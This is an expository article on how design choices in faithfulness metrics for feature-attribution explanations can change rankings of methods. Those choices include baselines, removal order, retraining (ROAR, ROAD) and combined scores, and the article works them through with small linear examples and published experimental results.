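# Researcher degrees of freedom in faithfulness metrics for explanations

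## What faithfulness metrics measure and what their designers must choose

A neural network that classifies photographs or scores loan applications gives no reasons for its answers. Explanation methods try to supply the reasons afterwards, usually by marking the parts of the input that mattered most to the output. Faithfulness is the extent to which such an explanation reflects the model's behaviour on that input, and a faithfulness metric is a procedure for measuring it numerically. Some papers call faithfulness "fidelity". The vocabulary is generally inconsistent, and Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that researchers use one term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity.

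A faithfulness score matters because people act on explanations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe a clinician who uses an explanation to decide whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. They also discuss lenders in the United States, who must by law tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. An unfaithful explanation would mislead the clinician or the applicant, even though it might look sensible.

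Faithfulness cannot be measured directly, so most metrics estimate it by removing or keeping the features that an explanation ranks highest and recording how the model's output changes. The designer of such a metric must decide what replaces a removed feature, how much to remove, which output to record, how to normalise and average the results, and how small a change must be to count as no change. Each decision has several defensible options, and the option chosen can change which explanation method scores best. Psychologists call such choices researcher degrees of freedom.

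### Attribution methods and selected rationales

An attribution method gives each input feature, such as a pixel, a word or a table column, a number for its importance to one model output. A selected rationale only picks out a subset of the features, such as two sentences of a film review, without scoring them. Evaluators commonly convert attributions into rationales by keeping the *k* features with the highest scores. This loses information, since the scores (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) yield the same rationale at *k* = 1.

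Seven attribution methods recur in the experiments on faithfulness metrics. Here, f(x) is the model's output on input x, and the baseline is whatever replaces a removed feature.

- Gradient saliency takes the size of the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, which measures how strongly a tiny change in that feature would move the output.
- Gradient times input multiplies that derivative, sign included, by the feature's value.
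- Integrated Gradients averages the derivative along a path, usually a straight line, from a baseline input to the real one and multiplies the average by the feature's distance from its baseline, so that the scores add up to the difference in output between the two inputs.
- Occlusion replaces one feature or patch at a time with the baseline and records the fall in output.
- Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), the invention of Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, starts from the output score and shares it out backwards through the layers of the network, keeping the total constant from layer to layer.
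- SHAP approximates Shapley values, a device from game theory that scores a feature by the weighted average change in output when it joins each possible subset of the other features.
- RISE, from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, dims random parts of an image towards black thousands of times and scores each pixel by the average output over the copies that left it visible.

These methods measure different things. A derivative shows which changes would make an image look more or less like a car to the model, but not which parts of the image are evidence for a car. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) uses this distinction to explain why gradient saliency did badly in its tests. Several of the methods also need a baseline of their own to produce a score, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey,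 2026) concludes from a survey of the field that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. Comparing two methods therefore also means comparing their assumptions, using a metric that adds its own.

### Why evaluators need indirect tests

A classifier's accuracy is easy to check against labelled test images, but explanations have no such labels. To write down the correct explanation of a prediction, an expert would have to understand how the network decides, which is what the explanation was supposed to show. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) therefore calls it generally impossible to collect "ground truth" explanations.

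Petsiuk and colleagues object to judging explanations by which parts of the input people think ought to matter. A network may recognise a car partly by the road it is on. A correct explanation will then highlight the road, but a score based on a hand-drawn box around the car will count this against it. Bach and colleagues met the same difficulty with handwritten digits. LRP gave high scores to blank areas next to a 3, where ink would make the digit an 8, though a person could mistake those scores for an error. When they inverted those blank pixels, the network's score for "3" fell quickly and the image turned into an 8.

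Agreement with people measures plausibility, and a method can do well on plausibility but poorly on tests of faithfulness. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets with human-marked evidence, measured both. On film reviews, the model's attention (the weights it places on words while processing them) scored 0.417 for agreement with the human markings. LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, scored 0.280. On comprehensiveness, a removal test defined below, LIME scored higher, with 0.187 against 0.129 for attention. If comprehensiveness measures anything close to faithfulness, choosing by human agreement would have meant picking the less faithful method here.

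A removal test assumes that taking away what the model relied on should change its output. This is reasonable, but the test measures the model's behavior on an altered input, not on the one that the explanation was about.

### The standard metrics and where they came from

The earliest of these tests is pixel flipping. Bach and colleagues took images of handwritten digits whose pixels ran from −1 to 1 and flipped pixels by multiplying them by −1. The score for the true digit dropped quickly when they started with the pixels that LRP scored highest, and much more slowly when they started with those whose LRP scores were closest to zero. Flipping works on these images because nearly every pixel is close to pure black or pure white. The researchers foresaw problems with photographs, where a grey box might hide a flower but would not hide a grey road or a koala's fur.

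Samek, Binder and colleagues extended the procedure to colour photographs by replacing whole regions instead of single pixels. They named the order of removal "most relevant first". The opposite order, least relevant first, reverses the reading of the result: a good explanation should then leave the output nearly unchanged for as long as possible. To reduce a curve to one number they introduced the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average fall in output over the steps of removal. With x⁽ᵏ⁾ for the input after k steps and L for the number of steps,

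AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], summed over k = 0, 1, …, L,

which they then averaged over all test images. A higher value is better. Step 0 is the untouched input, where the fall is zero by definition, and the divisor L + 1 counts it.

Petsiuk and colleagues gave the field its two most familiar names. Deletion removes pixels from most to least important and takes the area under the curve of the class probability, so a lower score is better. Insertion begins with an input made only of baseline and restores pixels, most important first; here a higher score is better. In their simplest discrete form both are plain means:

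Deletion = 1/L × Σ f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) and Insertion = 1/L × Σ f(z⁽ᵏ⁾), summed over k = 1, …, L,

where z⁽ᵏ⁾ is the baseline input with the first k groups of features restored.

For text, DeYoung and colleagues defined a pair of metrics on a selected rationale R. Let x∖R be the input without the rationale and x_R the rationale alone. Then

Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x∖R) and Sufficiency = f(x) − f(x_R),

with f the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. High comprehensiveness is good, since it means that the model lost something it needed. Low sufficiency is good, since it means that the rationale alone nearly reproduces the original output. (The name invites the opposite reading.) Comprehensiveness can go below zero, when the model grows more confident without the supposed evidence.

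Attribution scores need a cut-off before either formula applies, and DeYoung and colleagues offered two options. The first keeps as many tokens (roughly, words) as human annotators marked on average in that dataset. The second averages the metric over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens, which they also called AOPC. They reported the scores of randomly ordered tokens for comparison, because the size of these numbers depends heavily on the model. On the film reviews, random ordering reached a comprehensiveness of 0.058, which makes attention's 0.129 less impressive than it looks alone.

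### A worked example

Suppose a model with three features computes f = 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2c, the input is a = b = c = 1, so that f = 1, and the baseline is 0. In this rare case, everyone would agree that a matters most, then b, then c. All seven methods above return that order if they use the same baseline.

Suppose explanation A ranks the features a, b, c and explanation B ranks them c, b, a. Deleting the features in A's order gives outputs of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 (mean 0.233), and deleting them in B's order gives 0.8, 0.5 and 0 (mean 0.433). Inserting them gives 0.5, 0.8 and 1 in A's order (mean 0.767) and 0.2, 0.5 and 1 in B's order (mean 0.567).

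| Metric | A: a, b, c | B: c, b, a | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, mean of three steps | 0.233 | 0.433 | lower |
| Insertion, mean of three steps | 0.767 | 0.567 | higher |
| AOPC, counting step 0 | 0.575 | 0.425 | higher |
| Comprehensiveness, top feature | 0.5 | 0.2 | higher |
| Sufficiency, top feature | 0.5 | 0.8 | lower |

Every metric ranks A first. In a purely additive model, the output with only a given set of features present and the output with only that set absent sum to a constant, here 1. Each explanation's deletion and insertion means therefore also sum to 1, so the two metrics must agree about this model if they share a baseline and a schedule of steps. This agreement is no longer guaranteed when features interact, as they do in any deep network, and published metrics do disagree.

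The example also shows that the same explanation can get different values under the same metric name. Leaving step 0 out of AOPC gives A a score of 0.767 instead of 0.575. Joining the points of A's deletion curve with straight lines, starting from the untouched input, gives an area under the curve of 0.4 instead of 0.233. Neither change affects the ranking, because A's curve lies below B's at every step until both reach zero. But a reader who compared 0.4 from one paper with 0.233 from another would mistake a difference in calculation for a difference between two explanations.

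If they use the same baseline, insertion and removal in least-relevant-first order are the same experiment except for how they treat the end points. Insertion passes through the inputs {a}, {a, b} and {a, b, c}, and removal passes through the same inputs in reverse.

### Researcher degrees of freedom

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, coined the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data, such as whether to gather more, which observations to exclude, which conditions to compare and which variables to control for. In about 30 articles in one psychology journal, they found that researchers had discarded reaction times as "too fast" if they were below 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, more than two standard deviations below the mean, or in the fastest 2.5%. None of these rules is necessarily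 wrong, so a researcher can justify any of them.

Simmons and colleagues simulated thousands of experiments in which there was no effect to find. A single test fixed in advance would produce a false positive 5% of the time. Being able to choose between two outcome measures or their average raised the rate to 9.5%. Adding three more ordinary freedoms (collecting extra data after a first look, controlling for gender, dropping one of three conditions) raised it to 61%. They also ran a real experiment with the same freedoms and got a statistically significant result that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" had made students almost a year and a half younger.

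They attributed the behaviour to real ambiguity about the best decision, combined with the wish for a positive result, and did not accuse anyone of bad faith. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, went further and argued that the problem can arise without any search. A researcher may run only one analysis, chosen sensibly in the light of the data, and still get a misleading result, because other data would have led to a different, equally sensible analysis. They distinguished this from "fishing", where someone runs many tests and reports the best, and worried that even the phrase "researcher degrees of freedom" suggested conscious trickery. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, a paper on rerunning a study under many defensible settings, likewise describe the forking paths as a model of ordinary research, including their own.

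The idea also applies to faithfulness metrics. A significance test has a nominal error rate of 5%, so Simmons and colleagues could measure how far practice departed from it. Deletion scores have no such rate, but the designers' choices can distort a ranking, which is usually used to claim that a new attribution method beats the older ones. The people making these choices often developed one of the methods being ranked. Bach and colleagues introduced pixel flipping in the same paper as LRP. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced deletion and insertion in the same paper as RISE, which scored best on both metrics for both networks they tested. This is weak evidence of bias, since anyone who invents a method needs some way to test it. Samek, Binder and colleagues, several of whom had worked on LRP, found it the best of three methods. They raised the concern about bias themselves and answered that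 their test does not depend on the conservation rule that defines LRP.

RISE also documents a small design choice, how to remove pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues knew that one can blacken, grey, blur or crop them. For insertion, they started from a blurred image. Their main reason was sound, since a classifier may mistake an oval region pasted on a plain canvas for a balloon, and blur avoids such sharp edges. Their other reason was that this option "gives higher scores for all methods". For deletion, they kept a constant colour because blurring small regions hardly fools a good classifier. They disclosed all this and treated every method alike. Still, the choice depended partly on the scores, and a setting that raises every score can raise some more than others.

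### How the choices multiply

The four papers that established these tests already differ in nearly every setting.

| Source | What replaces a feature | How much goes | What the test reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach and colleagues | The pixel's value with its sign reversed | Single pixels, in order of score | Curves of the prediction score |
| Samek and colleagues | Random values from a uniform distribution | 100 regions of 9 × 9 pixels, 15.7% of the image | AOPC of the class score, over 5,040 images and 10 repeats |
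| Petsiuk and colleagues | A constant for deletion, blur for insertion | The whole image, a fixed number of pixels per step | Area under the class probability |
| DeYoung and colleagues | Nothing; the token disappears | The human average, or 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens | Fall in probability of the predicted class |

Some of these differences come from the type of data. A pixel removed from an image has to be replaced with something, whereas a word can simply be dropped from a sentence. Other differences are matters of judgement that the definition of faithfulness does not settle. Shanklin and colleagues argue that "accurately reflects the model's behaviour" is an incomplete specification, which each metric completes differently. On this view, two metrics can conflict without either being faulty, because they may be testing different claims about the model. DeYoung and colleagues were also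 cautious about their own metrics, calling the measurement of faithfulness an open question and declining to favour any single score.

Suppose a designer faces just five choices: the baseline, the amount removed, the output to read, the rule for normalising and averaging, and the tolerance, meaning how large a change the metric treats as no change. If each choice has three reasonable options, there are 3⁵ = 243 distinct metrics. With four options each, there are 1,024.

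A designer could defend any of the 243 metrics, but many of them will produce the same ranking, as the variants in the worked example did. Some combinations of choices are redundant, since a tolerance has no effect on a plain average of falls in output. When only two methods are compared, the 243 metrics can produce only two strict rankings. If a paper reports only one of the metrics, its readers cannot tell whether the other 242 would have given the same ranking.

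## What replaces the removed features

Evaluators commonly replace a removed pixel with a baseline of black, white, the dataset's average colour, random noise or blur, and some use a second program to fill in something plausible. Wang and Wang (2022) observe in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* that no baseline has a theoretical justification as truly uninformative. Researchers who switch off activations inside a model similarly choose among zero, the mean and a value from another input.

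Two papers that both report a zero baseline may have filled the removed pixels with different colours, because "zero" can refer to the pixel value before or after standardisation. Most image classifiers take standardised inputs, for which the software subtracts the dataset's average colour from each pixel and divides by the standard deviation. After that step, zero is the average colour, a brownish grey, and black is roughly −2. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual constants for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With these constants, black is −2.1, −2.0 and −1.8 in the red, green and blue channels.

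### A reversal in a linear model

The difference between 0 and −2 is enough to reverse a ranking, even in a linear model with two features. Let f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Replacing feature i with its baseline value bᵢ lowers the output by

wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ).

An explanation gets the best possible deletion score if it ranks the features from the largest to the smallest value of this quantity. Since the quantity contains bᵢ, changing the baseline can change the best order.

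A linear model with weights w = (2, 1) gives f = 5 on the input x = (1, 3). Gradient saliency scores the features by their weights, 2 and 1, and ranks feature 1 first. Gradient times input scores them 2 and 3 and ranks feature 2 first. The deletion test replaces the features with a baseline value in ranked order, and a lower mean output is better. With baseline 0, the outputs are 2 and 0 for gradient times input (mean 1.0) and 3 and 0 for saliency (mean 1.5), so gradient times input does better. With baseline −2, the outputs are 0 and −6 for gradient times input (mean −3.0) and −1 and −6 for saliency (mean −3.5), so saliency does better.

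| Baseline | Fall from replacing feature 1 | Fall from replacing feature 2 | Gradient times input | Saliency | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (about black) | 6 | 5 | −3.0 | −3.5 | Saliency |
| −1 | 4 | 4 | −1.0 | −1.0 | Tie |
| 0 (average colour) | 2 | 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Gradient times input |
| 2 (nearly white) | −2 | 1 | 5.0 | 6.5 | Gradient times input |

Every row uses the same model, input and two explanations. In the last row, "removing" both features raises the output from 5 to 6. The ranking of the explanations reverses at the same point under insertion as under deletion, because the two metrics must agree in an additive model.

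This pattern arises because, when the baseline lies far below every feature value, the differences xᵢ − bᵢ are all large and their ratios are close to 1. The weights therefore determine the order, and saliency consists of those weights. When the baseline is closer to the inputs, the feature values also affect the order.

Wang and Wang also use a linear model to argue that pixel flipping is an unfair test of saliency, because it tests a feature's contribution (weight times input) rather than sensitivity. This is correct when the baseline is zero. But when the baseline is −2, saliency scores best even though it still doesn't measure contribution, so the supposed mismatch between method and metric also depends on the baseline.

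Some methods can avoid the problem by using the same baseline as the metric. In a linear model, Integrated Gradients and occlusion then score each feature exactly wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), and no other order can beat theirs. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, tested how much this matters in a deep network. They computed Shapley values with four ways of filling removed patches and scored them with the same four, on two metrics. Matching fillings scored best in six of the eight comparisons and were less than 0.002 behind the best in the other two. The advantage was limited, though. In one test, a mismatch lowered the score for Shapley values from 0.47 to 0.40, which still beat 0.35 for LRP.

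### Noise baselines

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) extend the argument to linear models with any number of features. They prove that with a zero baseline, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all reach the best possible deletion score, because all four order the features by wᵢxᵢ. In the proof, the drop from the first of d removals lowers the output at all d steps, the drop from the second lowers it at d − 1 steps, and so on, so the total output is lowest when the largest drops come first.

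They then consider a baseline that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature instead of replacing it. They state that the best deletion scores under this baseline go to saliency and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input and equals saliency in a linear model. This has the sign wrong. The noise averages ½, so adding it to feature i raises the expected output by wᵢ/2, and starting with the smallest weights keeps the output lowest. Saliency starts with the largest weights, which is the worst possible order. In the example above, its order takes the expected output from 5 to 6 and then 6.5 (mean 6.25), while the opposite order gives 5.5 and then 6.5 (mean 6.0).

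The proposition holds for noise that lowers the output. With noise between −1 and 0, saliency's order gives a mean of 3.75 and the opposite order gives 4.0. Noise that averages zero leaves a linear model's expected output unchanged, so every explanation gets the same expected score. The broader claim of Picard and colleagues still holds after the correction, because only the weights matter with additive noise, while the feature values also matter with a zero baseline. But the proposition does not cover the uniform-noise baseline in their experiments, which replaces a pixel with a random value. In a linear model, this is equivalent on average to a constant baseline of ½.

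### Rankings of methods for image classifiers

No formula gives the best order for a deep network, so the effect of the baseline has to be measured in experiments. Picard and colleagues ranked more than 15 attribution methods with each of 11 baselines, using more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs and ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Five of the baselines replace the removed pixels with a single colour, two use noise, two shuffle the image's own pixels and two scramble its frequency components. The deletion ranking changed so much between baselines that they call the metric unreliable for comparing methods. They found the same instability when they tested a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, with 9 baselines and 6,000 explanations.

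Blücher and colleagues found that the ranking of explanation methods can depend on what replaces the removed patches. When they filled the patches with content from a random training image, Integrated Gradients ranked first on deletion, ahead of LRP and saliency. When they filled them using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, LRP ranked first, followed by saliency and then Integrated Gradients. Across 40 settings (five fillings, four patch sizes, two networks), they counted 17 different deletion rankings. To see which choice mattered most, they removed patches at random and measured how much the remaining output varied with each choice. The typical spread was 0.188 for the filling, 0.074 for the number of patches, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the patches. They note that an adversary could pick the setting that suits a favoured method, and *From Flexibility to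 Manipulation* demonstrates this kind of manipulation.

Stassin and colleagues used faithfulness metrics to score nine attribution methods and three dummy ones (random values, an edge detector and a blob in the centre of the image) on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, with black, white, random and uniform baselines. They compared the scores from different baselines using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of methods in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. For pixel flipping, some pairs of baselines gave a τ below 0.2, which means that fewer than 60% of pairs of methods kept their order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

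The baseline also affected whether metrics appeared to be related. Pixel flipping and a metric that checks whether the output rises as features return had a correlation of −0.67 with the white baseline and −0.01 with the uniform one. Selectivity's scores under any two baselines had a correlation above 0.85. This may be because Selectivity removes patches of 14 × 14 pixels, but Stassin and colleagues did not vary the patch size.

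Insertion seemed to be another exception, because Picard and colleagues got much the same insertion ranking for ResNet-50 with every baseline. According to the theory for linear models, insertion should be just as sensitive to the baseline as deletion is. Their explanation is that insertion depends heavily on how a network handles images unlike anything in its training data.

### Inputs unlike the training data

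A classifier trained on ordinary photographs may give a lower output when half of a photograph's pixels are blacked out, either because the evaluator removed evidence or because the image is now out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification was therefore still in the remaining tenth of the pixels, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

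An explanation can score well because removing its top-ranked pixels quickly makes the image strange. Wang and Wang compared random removal with Grad-CAM, a method that marks smooth regions using a late layer of the network. In the early steps, random removal lowered the output of VGG-16, an older image classifier, faster than Grad-CAM did, with both a zero and a noise baseline. The attribution methods that did best had top pixels scattered across the image. To separate the effect of scatter from that of location, Wang and Wang took the 15,000 to 30,000 pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest, out of about 50,000, and removed them in random order. This beat both Grad-CAM's own order and fully random removal. Location and scatter therefore both affected the score, although scatter has nothing to do with what the model relied on. Stassin and colleagues also found that random maps ranked well on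 pixel flipping with ResNet-50.

Picard and colleagues measured how strange an altered image is by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal features. They then checked the images at the steps where each metric accumulates 80% of its score, a cut-off they chose. They report that these images are strongly out-of-distribution for insertion and fairly normal for deletion. In insertion, a good explanation raises the class probability while most of the image is still baseline. They argue that the methods that score best are those that bring the image close to the training data in the fewest steps, and that these are largely the same methods whatever the baseline. This account is plausible but rests on where the score accumulates. It shows that the insertion ranking's stability across baselines is poor evidence that the ranking is right, but not that the ranking is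 wrong.

### Removing information while keeping the image realistic

Picard and colleagues want a baseline to remove the information in a region and leave an image that the network can handle normally. They found a trade-off among existing baselines, because those that removed more information also pushed images further from the training data. They measured removal by how far the network's raw class scores fell. Even the plain baselines carried some information for the network, since a ResNet-50 confidently assigned images made only of a plain baseline to some class in most cases.

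Inpainting, where a generator fills the hole to suit its surroundings, keeps the image realistic but can restore the evidence that was removed. Picard and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful explanation marks the snow, the evaluator deletes it, and the generator fills the gap with more snow. The classifier's output barely changes, so the faithful explanation gets a bad score. They also show two quite different masks, one random and one structured. A diffusion model fills both with nearly the same content, so they would get similar deletion scores.

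Blücher and colleagues defend inpainting. They judge a baseline by the probability the network still assigns to the original class after random removal, and take a high probability as a sign that the network can handle the altered images. Diffusion inpainting scored highest. They also compared it with a vision transformer that can omit patches without replacing them, and the two kinds of removal had very similar effects on the output.

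Picard and colleagues want the output to fall, so by their standard a high output counts against a baseline. But the output alone cannot show whether a baseline is good, because it stays high both when the network sensibly ignores the filling and when the filling reveals the answer. The comparison with omitted patches supports the first explanation for average images, though the husky shows that the second can still apply to a particular image. Realistic pixels do not guarantee a good baseline either. Patches from other training photographs lowered the output steeply because they introduced contradictory content.

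### Retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the network so that the altered images are no longer unfamiliar to it. Their procedure, remove and retrain (ROAR), computes an explanation for every training and test image, replaces a fixed share of the pixels, those ranked most important, with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the result. The score is the new network's accuracy, and a sharper fall indicates a better explanation.

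The first test of ROAR, which retrains the model after removing features, used artificial data with 16 features, of which 4 carried information about the label. The features were ranked in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones at the top. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, which made this order look informative. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features had been removed and only the useful ones were left. On three large image datasets, gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of saliency that discards negative signals) did no better than random rankings under ROAR. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, two ways of combining many noisy estimates, clearly did better.

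The method takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 estimators at five levels of removal and trained five networks for each combination, or 450 networks per dataset. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) describes three training runs for each of eight methods at five levels. It gives results only for the small images of CIFAR-10 because ImageNet would have needed too much retraining.

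Retraining also means that the network producing the score is not the one the explanations describe, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020) treats ROAR as more of a test of which features matter in the dataset, and AOPC as a test of the particular model. If two features carry the same information and the original model uses only one, an explanation that correctly names that feature gets no credit under ROAR, because the retrained network learns to use the other.

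*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives a small example in which ROAR ranks the wrong explanation higher. Each input is two random bits, and the label is the first bit. One attribution map marks the bit the model is said to rely on, which may be either. Another always marks the first bit, whatever the model does. The map that doesn't depend on the model gets the better ROAR score, because deleting the first bit always removes the information about the label, while the other map sometimes marks the second bit and leaves the first in place.

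### Filling gaps from neighbouring pixels

A further fault in ROAR comes from the shape of the hole. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, the evaluator greys it out, and the new network learns to read the answer from the position of the grey patch. Accuracy stays high, and the good explanation scores badly. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, express the problem with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For the class C, the mask M and the filled image x′,

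I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side of the equation is the information available to the retrained network. The right side has three terms: the information in the remaining pixels, which the test should measure, the information in the mask's shape, and a correction that offsets the shape's influence. If a constant fills the removed pixels, anyone can recover the mask from the image, so the correction is zero and the shape's information counts in full. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values, and it reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85% for full images.

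Rong and colleagues fill in the missing pixels in a way that is hard to detect. Each one becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weight 1/6 for the four direct ones and 1/12 for the diagonal ones, plus a little noise. When missing pixels are next to each other, the program solves for their values together. Tomsett and colleagues had earlier found little agreement among tests without retraining, so Rong and colleagues checked whether the new filling would improve it. The table gives the correlation between rankings of eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

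| Rankings compared | Constant colour | Average of neighbours plus noise |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Since retraining now made little difference to the ranking, Rong and colleagues dropped it and called the resulting method remove and debias (ROAD). ROAD took 33 seconds per attribution method, 0.9% of the 3,903 seconds ROAR took. Replacing the constant colour with the new filling also moved the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients from last to first of four variants when the most relevant features were removed first and the model was retrained. Hooker and colleagues had used a constant colour when they concluded that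 classic SmoothGrad was worse than a single estimate, so their conclusion may be partly due to their choice of filling.

Greater consistency is encouraging, but two tests can agree because they share a bias. Song and colleagues found such a bias in ROAR and ROAD by blurring attribution maps before scoring them. Blurring uses no knowledge of the model, so by the data processing inequality it cannot add information about the model to the map. Yet it improved 76 of 81 average scores under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. The cause seems to be the shape of the masks. On photographs of birds, removing half the pixels at random left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%. A network can recover scattered pixels from their neighbours, but not the contents of a solid block.

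This bias is the opposite of the one Wang and Wang found. Scattered masks score better than compact ones without retraining, but worse after it. The decision whether to retrain therefore partly determines whether gradient methods with speckled maps score better than methods with smooth ones.

However, the argument about information is weaker than it looks, because information about the model is not the same as faithfulness. Turning a map upside down keeps all its information but ruins it as an explanation. A blurred map could also be more faithful than a noisy original if the noise hid the right regions. Song and colleagues claim only that a better score is not, by itself, evidence of a more informative map, and their experiments support that.

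### Training on masked images from the start

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) attributes the problem to the model. As Picard and colleagues summarise the argument, a network's output on an out-of-distribution input depends on its built-in tendencies and random starting weights, which people don't expect an explanation to reflect. The corresponding remedy is to train the model on masked inputs too, so that they are no longer out of distribution when the evaluator uses them.

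If the training masks are random, their shapes cannot reveal the class, and one model can be used for every attribution method. This avoids both the leak that Rong and colleagues found and most of the retraining that ROAR requires. Results from Blücher and colleagues suggest that training on random masks could work. They compared two ResNet-50 networks, one of which was trained with a modern scheme that heavily distorts the images. When large parts of a photograph were covered in the average colour, the standard network lost confidence, but the other still classified it correctly, apparently because it had learned to ignore blank patches.

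Only someone who can train the model can use this remedy. An auditor with a finished medical classifier would have to build a second one and explain that instead, and the second may not rely on the same evidence as the first. Blücher and colleagues also object to the amount of computation required. The choice of baseline still matters, since a network that has learned to ignore grey patches may react to black ones.

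### Combining two orders of removal

Blücher and colleagues try to cancel the baseline's effect in the arithmetic. Let D be the deletion score and L the same average for least-relevant-first removal, so that a good explanation has a low D and a high L. Let R be the reference score, the average output under random removal. The explanation beats chance by R − D in one order and by L − R in the other, and the sum of the two is the symmetric relevance gain:

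SRG = (R − D) + (L − R) = L − D.

R depends strongly on the baseline, but it cancels when the two halves are added. R also limits how far an explanation can beat chance on each half. If outputs run from 0 to 1 and a harsh baseline gives R = 0.2, even a perfect explanation can beat chance by at most 0.2 on D and 0.8 on L. A gentle baseline reverses these limits. The two limits add up to 1 with either baseline.

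Across the 40 settings, with 100 ImageNet photographs, D alone produced 17 different rankings, L alone produced 23, and the symmetric relevance gain produced 7. Those 7 rankings differed only in the order of neighbouring methods in the lower part. The LRP score varied less across settings under the symmetric relevance gain, with a variance of 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 under D and 0.0128 under L.

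Picard and colleagues repeated the test with 12 attribution methods, 10 baselines and 14,000 explanations, and found the combined score as unstable as deletion and insertion. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues had used only baselines that remove little information. The two results are hard to compare directly because twelve methods can be ranked in many more ways than half a dozen can. Picard and colleagues also show that the ranks shift but give no count or correlation comparable to the figure of 7.

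The linear example shows that the combined score can still depend on the baseline. With baseline 0, gradient times input has D = 1.0 and L = 1.5, so its gain is 0.5, while saliency's is −0.5. With baseline −2, the two gains swap. Subtraction removes baseline effects that are the same for all explanations, but it cannot remove a change in which feature matters most, and that change causes the whole reversal in the linear model. Blücher and colleagues observed less disagreement across a particular set of fillings, which is useful to an evaluator who stays within that set.

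### A baseline computed from the model

Picard and colleagues propose avoiding the trade-off by searching for an image that is empty to the network under test, since an image that looks empty to a person may not be empty to the network. The last layer of a classifier turns a list of internal features into class scores. They look for an image that makes all those features zero, so that only the layer's fixed offsets determine the output. To keep the image from becoming arbitrary static, they hold the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset's average and adjust only how the frequencies line up.

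The resulting baseline images differ greatly between networks, which supports the claim that no single colour is neutral for all of them. Because the baseline does not depend on the photograph, it cannot restore the snow removed from behind a husky. On ResNet-50, it removed more information than existing baselines while staying closer to the training data.

Some of this success follows from the design. Picard and colleagues compare baselines on class evidence and distance to the nearest training image. By definition, an image with all features at zero produces almost no class evidence, and its distance to the nearest training image cannot be much more than the size of the smallest feature list in the training set. In a real test, the baseline fills only part of a photograph, and a patch that activates no features on its own may activate some when it sits next to part of a dog. They acknowledge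 that the search can also stop at an imperfect solution. They report how the new baseline performs on the trade-off but report no ranking of attribution methods under it, so it remains unknown which methods would rank higher with this baseline or whether it would make rankings more stable.

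## How much is removed, in what steps, and where the test stops

Even with a fixed baseline, an evaluator has to decide how many features to remove, how many to take at each step and when to stop. These decisions can change how two explanations rank only if their deletion curves cross.

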